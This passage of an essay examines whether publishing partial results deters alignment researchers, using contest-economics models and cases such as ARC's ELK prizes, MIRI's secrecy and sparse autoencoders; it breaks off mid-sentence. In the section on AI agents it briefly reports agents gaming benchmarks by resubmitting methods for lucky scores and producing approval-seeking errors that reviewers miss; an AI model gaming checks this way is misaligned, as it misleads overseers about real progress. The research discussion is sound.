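Researchers' beliefs about the penalty for coming second also matter. A biologist who overestimates the penalty may avoid a race that she would have found worthwhile. Better information about citations would correct this, and providing it would be much easier than changing how a field awards credit.

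### Prizes for progress

A contest organiser can also reward partial progress without requiring anyone to share their work. This isolates the effect of early credit, which gives people a reason to leave in the Bergstrom model. Lemus and Marshall (2023) tested such prizes in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, with 405 students in 81 Kaggle contests of up to five people. Each contest lasted 11 days, offered $100 in gift cards, and had a public leaderboard.

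In a third of the contests, the leader at the end won the full $100. In another third, whoever led after nine days won $30 and the final leader won $70. In the rest, the first person to pass a fixed score, or milestone, won $30 and the final leader won $70.

The milestone prize reduced the best result's prediction error by about a third of the average. The prize for leading after nine days had no significant effect on the best result. Neither prize significantly changed the total number of submissions, but both affected when people worked. For contests with a milestone, the lead in submissions was largest during the first four days. In contests with a prize on day nine, students submitted more than usual as that day approached and less than usual after the award.

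Bergstrom and colleagues were worried about that late drop. People worked for the early reward and then had less reason to continue, because only $70 remained. Even so, the results were no worse than with a single prize, perhaps because the early work had already improved the predictions. The students also faced no new entry cost when they continued, whereas Elton faces one at stage two, which makes it easier for him to leave.

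Lemus and Marshall used a model of the same 57 Kaggle competitions to look for the best way to divide a prize. Combining a milestone prize with a final prize did best on average, and increased submissions by 37 percent when they tailored the combination to each competition. They estimated that an organiser could save about half the budget this way and still get results as good as with a single final prize.

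Milestone prizes increased submissions by 37 percent when Lemus and Marshall tailored the milestone and the division of the money to each competition, but by only 8 percent when they used the same design for every competition. Giving the whole prize to the first person past a uniform milestone cut submissions by 85 percent. A milestone that is too easy ends the contest early, and one that is too hard gives people little hope of winning anything. Prizes on fixed dates depended much less on tailoring. Six equally spaced prizes increased submissions by about 30 percent whether or not Lemus and Marshall adjusted the amounts for each competition.

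In the student experiment, a sensible milestone could be set at the median winning score from an earlier contest, in which other students had solved the same problem. A funder of an unsolved problem has no such record and would have to guess both how difficult the milestone is and how large the reward should be. Paying whoever has made the most progress by a certain date removes the need to guess the milestone's difficulty, but someone must still be able to rank the contestants.

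Other research is less favourable to early prizes. Lemus and Marshall cite a laboratory experiment by Klein and Schmutzler (2021) in which a single prize at the end of a two-stage contest produced 41 percent more effort.

Awarding a prize for progress also reveals that someone has made progress. Gross cites a model of research contests by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir in which this news shows the other contestants that they are behind, but also makes them more optimistic that the problem can be solved. On a problem that many people suspect is impossible, the encouragement could easily be the stronger effect. The students in Lemus and Marshall's contests did not doubt that their problem could be solved, since their task was to fit a curve.

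### Entry, talent and delay

The evidence that disclosure reduces entry is suggestive. It rests mainly on the 13-person gap in Boudreau and Lakhani's genomics contest, which had about 245 people in each group. A study would need about 770 per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size. Gross's designers stayed away from sponsors who gave more feedback, but Lemus and Marshall found no significant change in entry when they randomly added a leaderboard. Public scores alone may deter people little, and the risk that a rival will copy their work may deter them more.

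The claim that the strongest people stay out has less support. In the contests where economists could compare people by ability, the weaker ones usually gave up first, as they do in the basic Bergstrom model. The exceptions were strong competitors who learned they had strong rivals. However, the model predicts that the best participants would leave when they have a tempting alternative, and none of the experiments gave them one.

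Every contest had a fixed deadline, so the economists measured the quality of the best result, not the time taken to reach a solution. Disclosure improved the best result by a wide margin when it helped people learn how to do better, as with open code or star ratings. When it told them only where they stood, the effect was small on Kaggle and harmful in the laboratory. For tasks that people can improve step by step, these results are evidence against the claim that sharing delays a solution. A hard stage offers no such steps, and the experiment that came nearest to one, by Deck and Kimbrough, favoured withholding information.

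## Whether alignment research is rewarded the way the model assumes

Unlike the contests economists studied, alignment research as a whole has no sponsor, score or deadline, so the Bergstrom model fits it only if researchers' careers create similar incentives. The model assumes that researchers want credit, that colleagues will recognise and reward a solution, that the stages come in a known order with known difficulties, and that starting a stage takes time or other resources. For the strongest researchers to enter first, it also assumes that outside options don't improve too quickly with ability.

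### A solution that colleagues may not recognise

The model's fixed reward for finishing first depends on colleagues agreeing that the problem matters and that someone has solved it. Not all colleagues agree that it matters. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. Many of the others may care about alignment for more ordinary reasons, such as wanting AI systems to follow instructions, but they are less certain to value a solution to the most extreme alignment failures.

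Agreeing that someone has solved the problem would be harder still. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers can't safely give a very powerful system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker systems, and then judge what the results imply. At best they can estimate the probability that the system is safe, and that estimate could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Some researchers doubt that alignment can be solved at all, as in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026).

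In the model, this kind of doubt strengthens the case against sharing. Suppose colleagues would recognise a correct solution to stage two only 60 percent of the time, while credit for stage one remained certain. The expected reward for stage two would fall from 30 to 18. Working on it alone would take 21 from Daniela, 15 in lost outside income and 6 in entry cost, so nobody would attempt the stage. If only the complete solution counted, the same doubt would reduce the expected reward for the whole problem from 90 to 54. Elton would stay out, but Daniela would still expect to gain 17 and would finish in three years on average.

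A field can't reserve credit for complete solutions if it can't tell which solutions are complete, so employers and funders have to judge alignment researchers by partial results, contrary to the recommendation drawn from the model. Dividing the credit evenly between the stages would also help less than before. Elton would stay for stage two only if colleagues had at least a 69 percent chance of recognising the solution.

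Narrower problems can have a clear finish. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists open problems that a proof would settle. One concerns Löb's theorem, a result in logic that lets two programs cooperate after reading each other's code and proving that the other will cooperate. The known argument shows that such proofs exist, and the open problem is how long they must be. Whoever solved it could claim priority in the usual way, but a proof would not settle how much the answer would do for the safety of real AI systems.

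### Stages in an unknown order

The model also assumes that everyone knows which stage comes next and how difficult it is, but alignment researchers disagree about both. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argued that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, and neglects the hard ones on which success probably depends. One reader replied that theorists can't agree on which problems those are. For example, the prominent theorist Paul Christiano once set out 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's list.

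Researchers may not be able to recognise a stage even after someone has solved it. Leo Gao, another of Wentworth's critics, compared this with the history of language models. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and hardly anyone at first noticed a paper by Kaplan and colleagues on how performance improves with scale, yet both now look like important steps. If a published alignment result turns out not to be a step towards the solution, its author doesn't delay the solution by leaving afterwards, and the people who stay to extend the result may be wasting their time.

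The difficulty of what remains is just as uncertain. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. According to another account of the same survey, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the respondents generally did not think that the field was on track to solve alignment or that existing research covered the plausible approaches well. Their answers show agreement that the problem is hard, but not agreement about how hard it is.

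In the model, nobody gives up in the middle of a stage, because a researcher learns nothing new about her chances from years of failure. But an alignment researcher often has to work on a problem for months to find out whether she has any idea how to approach it. If she then leaves, it may be because she learned that she was unlikely to succeed, which she would have learned whether or not anyone was publishing partial results.

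### What alignment researchers work for

There is little direct evidence on why alignment researchers choose their problems. *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026), a report on 15 online polls by the group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, covers opinions about the field but not motives. The closest evidence comes from *Quantitative analysis of interviews*, based on interviews with 97 AI researchers, most of them probably new to alignment. Almost all of those who might be interested said they would need to know more about the problem, or need a more specific research question or incentives. Those who weren't interested tended to feel it was not their problem. A published partial result could supply the specific question, which supports the view that sharing results draws people in, but the interviewees were only saying what they might do.

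Credit matters to some people already in the field. In the replies to Wentworth, one researcher thought almost all junior researchers spend too long writing papers. One good paper makes it easier to get the next position, and this researcher would have changed course sooner without short grants that required visible progress. Another commenter summarised what people used to say openly: the real problems are too difficult, "and I must eat and have friends", so they would work on something else.

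Recruiters think other people have a different motive. Levine appeals to the "civic" mathematician, who chooses problems for their benefit to people outside mathematics. That motive could change Elton's decision in the Bergstrom model. Once Daniela is working on stage two, Elton expects to lose 0.375 by joining her, so he stays out if he cares only about credit and income. But his help would cut the expected time to a solution from 1.5 years to 0.94. He would join if getting the solution a year sooner were worth at least 0.67 to him, about what he earns elsewhere in six weeks.

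In the variant where Daniela has the better outside option and leaves stage two to Elton, she would lose about 3.2 by joining him but would speed up the work by more than a year and a half. She too would join if she valued a year's speed-up at about six weeks of her other income. Modest concern for the outcome would be enough to bring either of them back.

But people who care about the outcome also consider how much difference they would make. Effective altruism, a movement that has brought many people into alignment, encourages them to choose neglected problems, because an extra person adds less when many are already working on a problem. The next table applies the model's formulas to Elton's choice in cases that Bergstrom and colleagues did not consider.

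| Already working on stage two | Elton's expected gain | Time his help would save | What a year's speed-up must be worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.0 | The stage would otherwise go unsolved | Nothing |
| Daniela | −0.4 | 7 months | 6 weeks of outside income |
| Two people like Daniela | −2.5 | 2 months | 2.4 years of outside income |
| Ten people like Daniela | −5.2 | 3 days | 101 years of outside income |

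Elton would be right to stay away from a stage that ten strong researchers were already working on. But published results might lead him to overestimate how many there are. Suppose ten people as able as Daniela publish on a topic, but nine of them are working on an easier problem that resembles stage two. If Elton thinks all ten are working on stage two, he will expect his help to save three days when it would save seven months.

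Sharing would then deter the very researchers who don't mind losing the credit, through a mechanism that isn't in the Bergstrom model. This is only a possibility, since nobody seems to have tested whether alignment researchers make this mistake. The mistake is most likely where people can't easily tell a partial result on a hard problem from a complete result on an easier one.

### The cost of getting started

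Starting in alignment has become cheaper because others now pay much of the cost. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded courses, fellowships and residencies for people outside the usual academic and company routes. Most don't require a PhD or earlier papers in machine learning. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic invited professors, company founders and senior engineers to apply for paid placements of six weeks to six months. Participants don't need a background in machine learning and receive a mentor, computing resources and time to study.

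In the model, such programmes reduce or remove the entry cost. However, the sponsor may also influence which problem people enter. Anthropic's residents work on problems outlined by its researchers and matched to the residents' interests. Readers of Levine's list choose for themselves from open problems organised by mathematical field, so specialists can begin with what they know.

The hardest problems may still be difficult to start working on. Wentworth thought that making any progress on them took roughly the skills of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience, and that newcomers had no substitute for years of technical study. One respondent put more weight on the willingness to remain confused, noting that Einstein needed about ten years to get from his first inkling to a result. For someone who works like that, the main obstacle to entry is going years without publications,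 and a six-month placement doesn't cover that time.

A doctoral student in physics described the difficulty in another reply. The student had a record of learning new subjects quickly and wanted to work on alignment, but had no concrete idea to pursue. Applying to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, seemed likely to lead to work on an easy problem. Other commenters gave conflicting advice, such as joining MATS anyway or ignoring the existing field and thinking from scratch. The student was held back by having no place to start, rather than by others having already taken the credit. A good partial result on a hard problem might have provided that starting point.

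### Pay and outside options

In the model, sharing drives away the strongest researchers only if their alternatives are much better than everyone else's, even allowing for their greater ability. Some alignment and safety work now pays very well. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, offers salaries of up to $503,000. METR has 35 staff, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people.

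Anthropic's residents receive the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so the best non-profit salaries for senior people can match at least some company pay. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports, based on LinkedIn figures, that vacancies related to AI safety rose 91 percent in a year. A data scientist on OpenAI's safety team could earn up to $325,000, and an analyst enforcing Anthropic's usage policies up to $285,000. Many of the vacancies have little to do with alignment. The salaries are maximums for particular jobs, and they don't show what universities pay or what companies offer their best people to build more capable systems.

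High pay for safety work doesn't necessarily attract people to hard alignment problems. Someone who could spend years on a problem with no known method could also take a well-paid job testing current systems, so that job is part of her outside option. Growth in the more measurable parts of AI safety may therefore make the hard problems harder to staff, even as it brings more people into the field.

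If Elton could earn $180,000 a year elsewhere and pay rose in proportion to ability, Daniela could earn $300,000. She would refuse stage two, even with no competitor, if her alternative paid more than $480,000. METR's top salary is above $480,000, but this comparison depends on an invented figure for Elton and on treating Daniela as exactly two-thirds more able than he is. Testing the model's assumption about pay properly would require data on what the same people could earn from different kinds of work, and a measure of their ability.

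Not everyone who moves to a company does so for the pay. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from a large charitable funder to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its AI model Claude. The debate that followed was about which problems someone in his position should work on.

### When progress is hard to see

Apart from any effect of sharing, researchers might avoid hard alignment problems because it is difficult to make visible progress on them. Wentworth gave the example of two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem illustrated by the diamond in the vault. She comes to understand why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge reach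 the right answer. He produces some small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and gets more funding.

This could have a large effect across a field, even if everyone were honest and hard-working. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, all with six-month grants. When each grant ends, 10 percent of those on the hard problem and 80 percent of those on the easy one have something to show, and only they get another grant. After a year, on average, 32 people would remain on the easy problem and fewer than one on the hard problem. This would happen even if no rival took anyone's credit and no one decided that the easy problem was more important.

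Wentworth added that many newcomers have no idea where to begin when they first see the central difficulty, so they "flinch" and go back to something easier. They may then tell themselves that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will handle the rest. He also suspected that company leaders prefer theories of alignment that let them keep building more powerful systems quickly.

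Several people who replied saw the same problem from a funder's side. If good work can go for years without visible results, a funder can't easily distinguish it from work that is going nowhere. A member of MATS wanted some of its researchers to have one or two years of unconditional funding, so they wouldn't have to prepare grant applications so soon. The findings of Bowkis and colleagues suggest that this difficulty is inherent in alignment research, and that better-informed funders would only partly solve it. Even experts' judgement is unreliable on many of the field's central questions.

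Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gave another reason some problems are neglected. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to allow the use of an AI system while it remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. They tend to be illegible to researchers and funders too, so they receive little attention. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives the example of how well AI systems can reason about philosophy.

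Dai went further and argued that solving legible problems, the ones leaders can see, may do harm, because leaders then deploy powerful systems sooner and leave less time for the problems they can't see. If he is right, publishing a partial result could make matters worse even if it drove no researchers away from hard problems. He also thought that making an illegible problem legible was almost as good as solving it. If so, a paper that explains a hidden difficulty without solving it would be one of the most valuable partial results to share.

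Replies to Dai's post pointed out weak points in his argument, which requires leaders to halt deployment when they can see an unsolved problem. One sceptic of this assumption noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Others pointed out that the post gave no examples of illegible problems, and that some problems may be neglected for good reason. Another thought that working on a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible. Christiano's view, as Dai summarised it, was that legible problems can be prerequisites for less legible ones, which would make work on them a genuine stage in solving the less legible ones.

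Wentworth's essay drew stronger objections. A later reviewer said that much of what Wentworth criticised was researchers sensibly choosing problems they could make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS researchers. Wentworth had blamed student clubs for recruiting people without enough skill, but a member of MATS replied that only about 20 percent of its recent researchers were undergraduates. Others thought theorists had done at least as much damage by spending years on approaches that led nowhere, with no experiments to correct them. Wentworth conceded that research on the internal workings of AI models might handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected it to have.

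Even so, his basic observation doesn't depend on which problems are the right ones. People who produce visible results find it easier to stay in a field than people who don't, and hard problems yield fewer visible results. This probably explains more of the movement away from hard alignment problems than the Bergstrom model does, because it doesn't require a known prize, known stages or a strong rival. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, though. One commenter who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years reported that the vast majority worked on tractable or comfortable problems. Nobody has followed a group of researchers to see who leaves and why.

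The two explanations partly overlap. Bob keeps his funding because funders accept partial results. If they waited for a complete solution, he would look no better than Alice and would lose his grant. But waiting would not help Alice, who left because she was making no progress. She would have left anyway, so sharing is not what deterred her.

The two explanations also lead to different remedies. If people leave because others can publish the easy stages, withholding partial results might keep them. If they leave because nobody can see their progress, sharing more would help. Some of those who replied to Wentworth wanted researchers to write up failed attempts, which would give someone like Alice a result to show for her months of work and save the next person from trying the same thing.

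### What rival developers would share

Companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do, face different rewards. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a 2020 forum post, applies Heesen's and Strevens's theories to them. Heesen's result holds only if early stages earn at least their fair share of the credit. The post argues that AI development probably fails this condition, because most of the benefit goes to whoever completes the last step. Companies therefore have good reason to keep earlier results secret.

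Strevens's contract looks more promising at first. He argues that sharing makes each competitor more likely to succeed eventually, without changing who would win if both could succeed. Suppose company A has a 60 percent chance of eventually succeeding and company B has a 40 percent chance, independently of each other. If both could succeed, each is equally likely to be first. A then wins 48 percent of the time, B wins 28 percent of the time, and otherwise nobody succeeds. If sharing raised their chances of success to 80 and 60 percent, A would win 56 percent of the time and B 36 percent, so both would sign the contract.

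Sharing can leave a company worse off if the other learns more from the exchange. If A's chance of being first when both can succeed fell from 50 to 30 percent, A would win 46 percent of the time, slightly less than without sharing. According to the post, leaders of successful companies also tend to believe they are ahead, which would make them reluctant to sign.

It concludes that companies are unlikely to share everything but could agree to share whatever is relevant to safety, since this should have little effect on who wins the race. The agreement would be harder to keep whenever a safety technique also made systems more capable. One suggestion for enforcing it is that companies state clearly in public what they have promised to share.

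The post is about whether a fixed group of developers will share their results, not about who enters or leaves, so it offers no evidence that sharing drives alignment researchers away. But it does show how AI companies' incentives differ from those of independent alignment researchers. The companies compete for a very large final reward, as in the example where stage two was worth 80 and stage one only 10. Independent researchers get their jobs and grants for partial results, and can't count on anyone recognising a final success.

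### AI agents as entrants

A researcher who publishes a partial result must now also expect AI agents to build on it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an April 2026 experiment that showed how quickly they can do so. The task was to train a stronger AI model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

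Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished when the agents' method was tried in production. Anthropic noted that this task, unlike most alignment research, has an outcome that can be scored.

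Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten failures that have public benchmarks, including deception and flattering agreement with users. They also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of these failures. The agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

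The contest was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their proposals, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. It still shows how cheaply someone with access to good agents can now start work on a problem that has a benchmark.

The agents also relied heavily on published work. Each group began with a survey of the literature, and when Chen and colleagues left the survey out in a trial on flattery, the improvement fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible gain. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Published work also narrowed the agents' choices. In the main flattery runs, 98 percent of the methods followed the same basic approach, taken from an earlier paper. Sharing a partial result may therefore lead to a lot of extra work on the next measurable step, most of it along the same lines as that result.

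None of this helps as much with problems that have no score. Chen and colleagues listed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are too hard to supervise for their approach to handle. Bowkis and colleagues warned that agents working on such tasks would make mistakes that human reviewers are especially likely to miss, partly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Even with benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score.

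People still seem to matter most in deciding what to work on. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans were pivotal in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, but someone had already given those agents a defined failure and a way to measure it. Anthropic wrote in its advertisement for residents that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more and more.

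The effect on human researchers is uncertain. Junior researchers who need a measurable result to get their first job may find that agents have already produced it. But agents may also make easy problems less rewarding relative to hard ones. In the Bergstrom example, Elton would stay for stage two if the value of his other work fell by about 7 percent. If that work is improving benchmark scores, agents costing $4 an hour could easily reduce its value by more than that.

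## What followed when alignment researchers published partial results

Nobody appears to have measured whether more or fewer people start working on an alignment problem after someone publishes a partial result on it. Researchers have counted safety papers and surveyed AI experts, but neither method measures this directly. The remaining evidence comes from the histories of particular problems where researchers shared their work or stopped sharing it.

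### What the counts can show

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, which works out to about 35 papers in 2020 and 1,290 in 2025.

A rise in papers usually means that new people have arrived. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers to growth in the number of authors rather than in papers per author. But new authors have arrived in almost every area of AI, and total papers at Silva's ten conferences nearly tripled in the same five years.

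Individual topics also surge for reasons unrelated to partial results. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that major AI topics often stay marginal for years and then take off at several conferences within one to three years. At the five conferences they studied, fewer than 340 papers a year were about language models until 2022, compared with 3,720 in 2025. Alignment topics that involve language models would probably have grown over this period even if no one had published a partial result on them.

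Many AI researchers may also have stayed out of alignment without ever considering it, and partial results can't have attracted or deterred those who had never heard of the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 47 percent of the 111 AI experts surveyed knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check.

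Conference counts also miss much alignment research because it appears in blog posts and reports. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, published its work on eliciting latent knowledge as an online report and invited the public to respond.

### A prize for eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's 2021 report described the problem of the diamond in the vault, the training strategies its researchers had thought of, and, for each strategy, a case in which it would fail. ARC treated the research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, the component that should report whether the diamond is still there. The breaker then describes a situation in which this training would produce the wrong kind of reporter.

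Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample found so far, even if ARC could defeat it with a new one. The largest prize, $50,000, was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

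These rules partly made up for the lack of any scale for measuring progress on the problem, because the list of counterexamples gave contestants a definite test to pass. In one counterexample, someone has replaced the camera with a simulation so convincing that the people watching could do nothing to reveal it. But a strategy that survives every known counterexample may still be far from working.

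The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals before 14 January, and that ARC awarded $70,000 to eight of those people. Far more proposals arrived in the following month, bringing the total to 197. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize. About one proposal in six won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800.

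ARC's totals do not separate established researchers from beginners. ARC gave prizes to four people, including David Dalrymple and Ramana Kumar, for ideas they had already put forward. A major purpose of the contest for everyone else was to help them understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so ARC also rewarded good ideas it already knew about.

One winner of the contest suggested that ARC give a quarter of the prize to Scott Viteri, because the winner thought the winning idea would have been half as likely without an earlier public comment by Viteri. The winner reasoned that half of the credit depended on both of them and split that half equally.

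Many people therefore tried the accessible part of the problem within about two months. No one appears to have traced what they did next. Some probably went back to other work, as Elton does in the Bergstrom model when he leaves after stage one. The contest gave them little financial reason to stay, because ARC offered no larger prize for a full solution. But most people who came for the contest would not have worked on the problem without it, so their departure would not mean the report had deterred them. The prizes also make it impossible to tell how many people the report would have attracted by itself.

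ARC, the group that knew the problem best, kept working on eliciting latent knowledge but concluded that it had to answer a more basic question first. It published a paper on the "presumption of independence", the common practice of assuming two quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Making this kind of reasoning precise was an open problem, and ARC described it as central to its approach. In 2026 Chen and colleagues still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks their automated researchers could not take on because the work was too hard to supervise.

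### MIRI stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, is the clearest example of an alignment group that chose to withhold its results. In 2014 it published a research agenda on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoning system would form beliefs and make decisions. The partial results that followed included logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and work on how programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once. In 2026 Levine was still offering mathematicians a problem about Löb's theorem that dealt with this kind of cooperation.

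Few machine learning researchers took up this work. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in its *2018 Update* that most people in the field looked at him "kind of funny" when he said such results excited him. Readers often misunderstood the papers' purpose. He also complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose main contribution was to make its authors less confused about something. Publishing a partial result is unlikely to attract people who can't see which larger problem it addresses.

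In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. One reason was its fear that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI systems before anyone knew how to align them. MIRI's reasons had little to do with credit.

MIRI used two analogies to explain the risk. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, keeps track of errors but does not make computers any faster. If alignment insights were like that, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. But researchers relied on probability theory to develop machine learning methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, even though the theory can't do this by itself. MIRI thought it very hard to know in advance which kind of insight it would find.

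Even a fairly small risk of speeding up dangerous AI could outweigh the benefit of publishing. Suppose publishing a result would bring a solution to alignment three months closer, but might also bring dangerous AI systems two years closer. These figures are invented, and MIRI gave none. If the aim is to have the solution first, publishing helps on average only if the chance of speeding up those systems is below 3/24, or 12.5 percent. A researcher who can't estimate that chance has a reason to wait, because she can publish later but can't withdraw a published result.

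MIRI acknowledged that the longer it withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would be to duplicate the work. It also noted that the worry about helping capabilities matters less if existing methods are already close to producing AGI, since new theory would then have little time to influence them.

The Bergstrom model doesn't include this kind of harm. If MIRI was right about the risk, publishing could be a mistake even if it brought the strongest researchers into the field. MIRI feared that its results would help companies build their systems, while Dai feared that solving the visible problems would encourage companies to deploy them.

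MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own research. Its researchers had noticed that they held back from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet considered, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and seemed to help them little. Soares compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which became far more useful to others after James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. In the Bergstrom model, withholding results helps only by keeping people in the race.

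MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism from outsiders. Recruitment held up at first. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a noted developer in the Haskell programming language, and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But MIRI had also become richer and had begun hiring engineers for work that previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Those changes could easily have hidden any harm that secrecy did to recruitment.

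The research did not lead to a solution. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on 323 documented events, records that Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky came to feel their alignment work had failed, and that MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. A reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff recruited largely for their technical knowledge could make the change. MIRI had strong technical researchers and had mostly withheld its results for six years before it left this hard problem, so sharing results cannot have been the main reason it left.

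Secrecy also made the failure less useful to everyone else. MIRI had said it would not release the technical details any time soon. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether an approach was hopeless or only unfinished, and someone may spend years on an approach that others have secretly abandoned. Song and Zhao's model describes the opposite mistake, in which a firm may abandon a stage that its rival has secretly solved.

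The wider study of agent foundations barely grew after MIRI changed its policy. Silva's data include about six papers on it in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent over that period, as many more people entered safety research and hardly any of them published on agent foundations at these conferences.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* links the decline of this work to the rise of large neural networks, which made abstract theory less convincing to donors. MIRI's silence may have contributed, but the period would have been difficult for the subject anyway.

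### The rush into sparse autoencoders

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has attracted far more people. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the items features and hope that each one will correspond to a recognisable concept. Training usually tries to minimise

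reconstruction error + λ × penalty for using many features,

where λ sets how much weight to give to using few features. Both terms are easy to calculate, so a researcher can readily show that a new design does better. It is much harder to find out whether the features are the ones the model actually uses, because nobody has a list of true features to compare them with.

Researchers showed in 2023 that dictionary learning could extract useful features from a language model. Others then trained larger dictionaries and released them publicly, so newcomers could study the features without paying to train a dictionary.

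*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about 34 papers on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and related methods in 2020, and about 657 in 2025. Silva's broader category of interpretability and understanding grew more than twentyfold, from about 19 conference papers to about 420, while the total number of papers at those conferences roughly tripled. General growth in AI research therefore explains only a small part of the increase, although the boom in language models may explain much more.

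*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's unsolved problems. Its co-authors include professors Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Bau of Northeastern University, as well as researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their participation shows that the subject could hold the interest of strong researchers, but it doesn't show that published results drew them to it.

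Many of the people who took up sparse autoencoders worked on something other than safety. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and assigned each a main topic. Only 17 were mainly about safety and alignment. Another 61 were about designing dictionaries or improving methods for studying features, and 20 were about how features combine in a model's reasoning, which is closer to the original aim of explaining how a model works. The remaining 40 covered uses such as information retrieval and speech analysis. A review of language processing will include many such uses, so safety's share may be higher elsewhere.

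In April 2024, the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to study their basic properties. The team gave this work a lower priority in March 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who were on the team, explained the decision with an experiment. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a model, including those that contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safeguards. They compared a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, with classifiers that used only a few features. They had expected the feature-based classifiers to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier that depends on a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental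 patterns.

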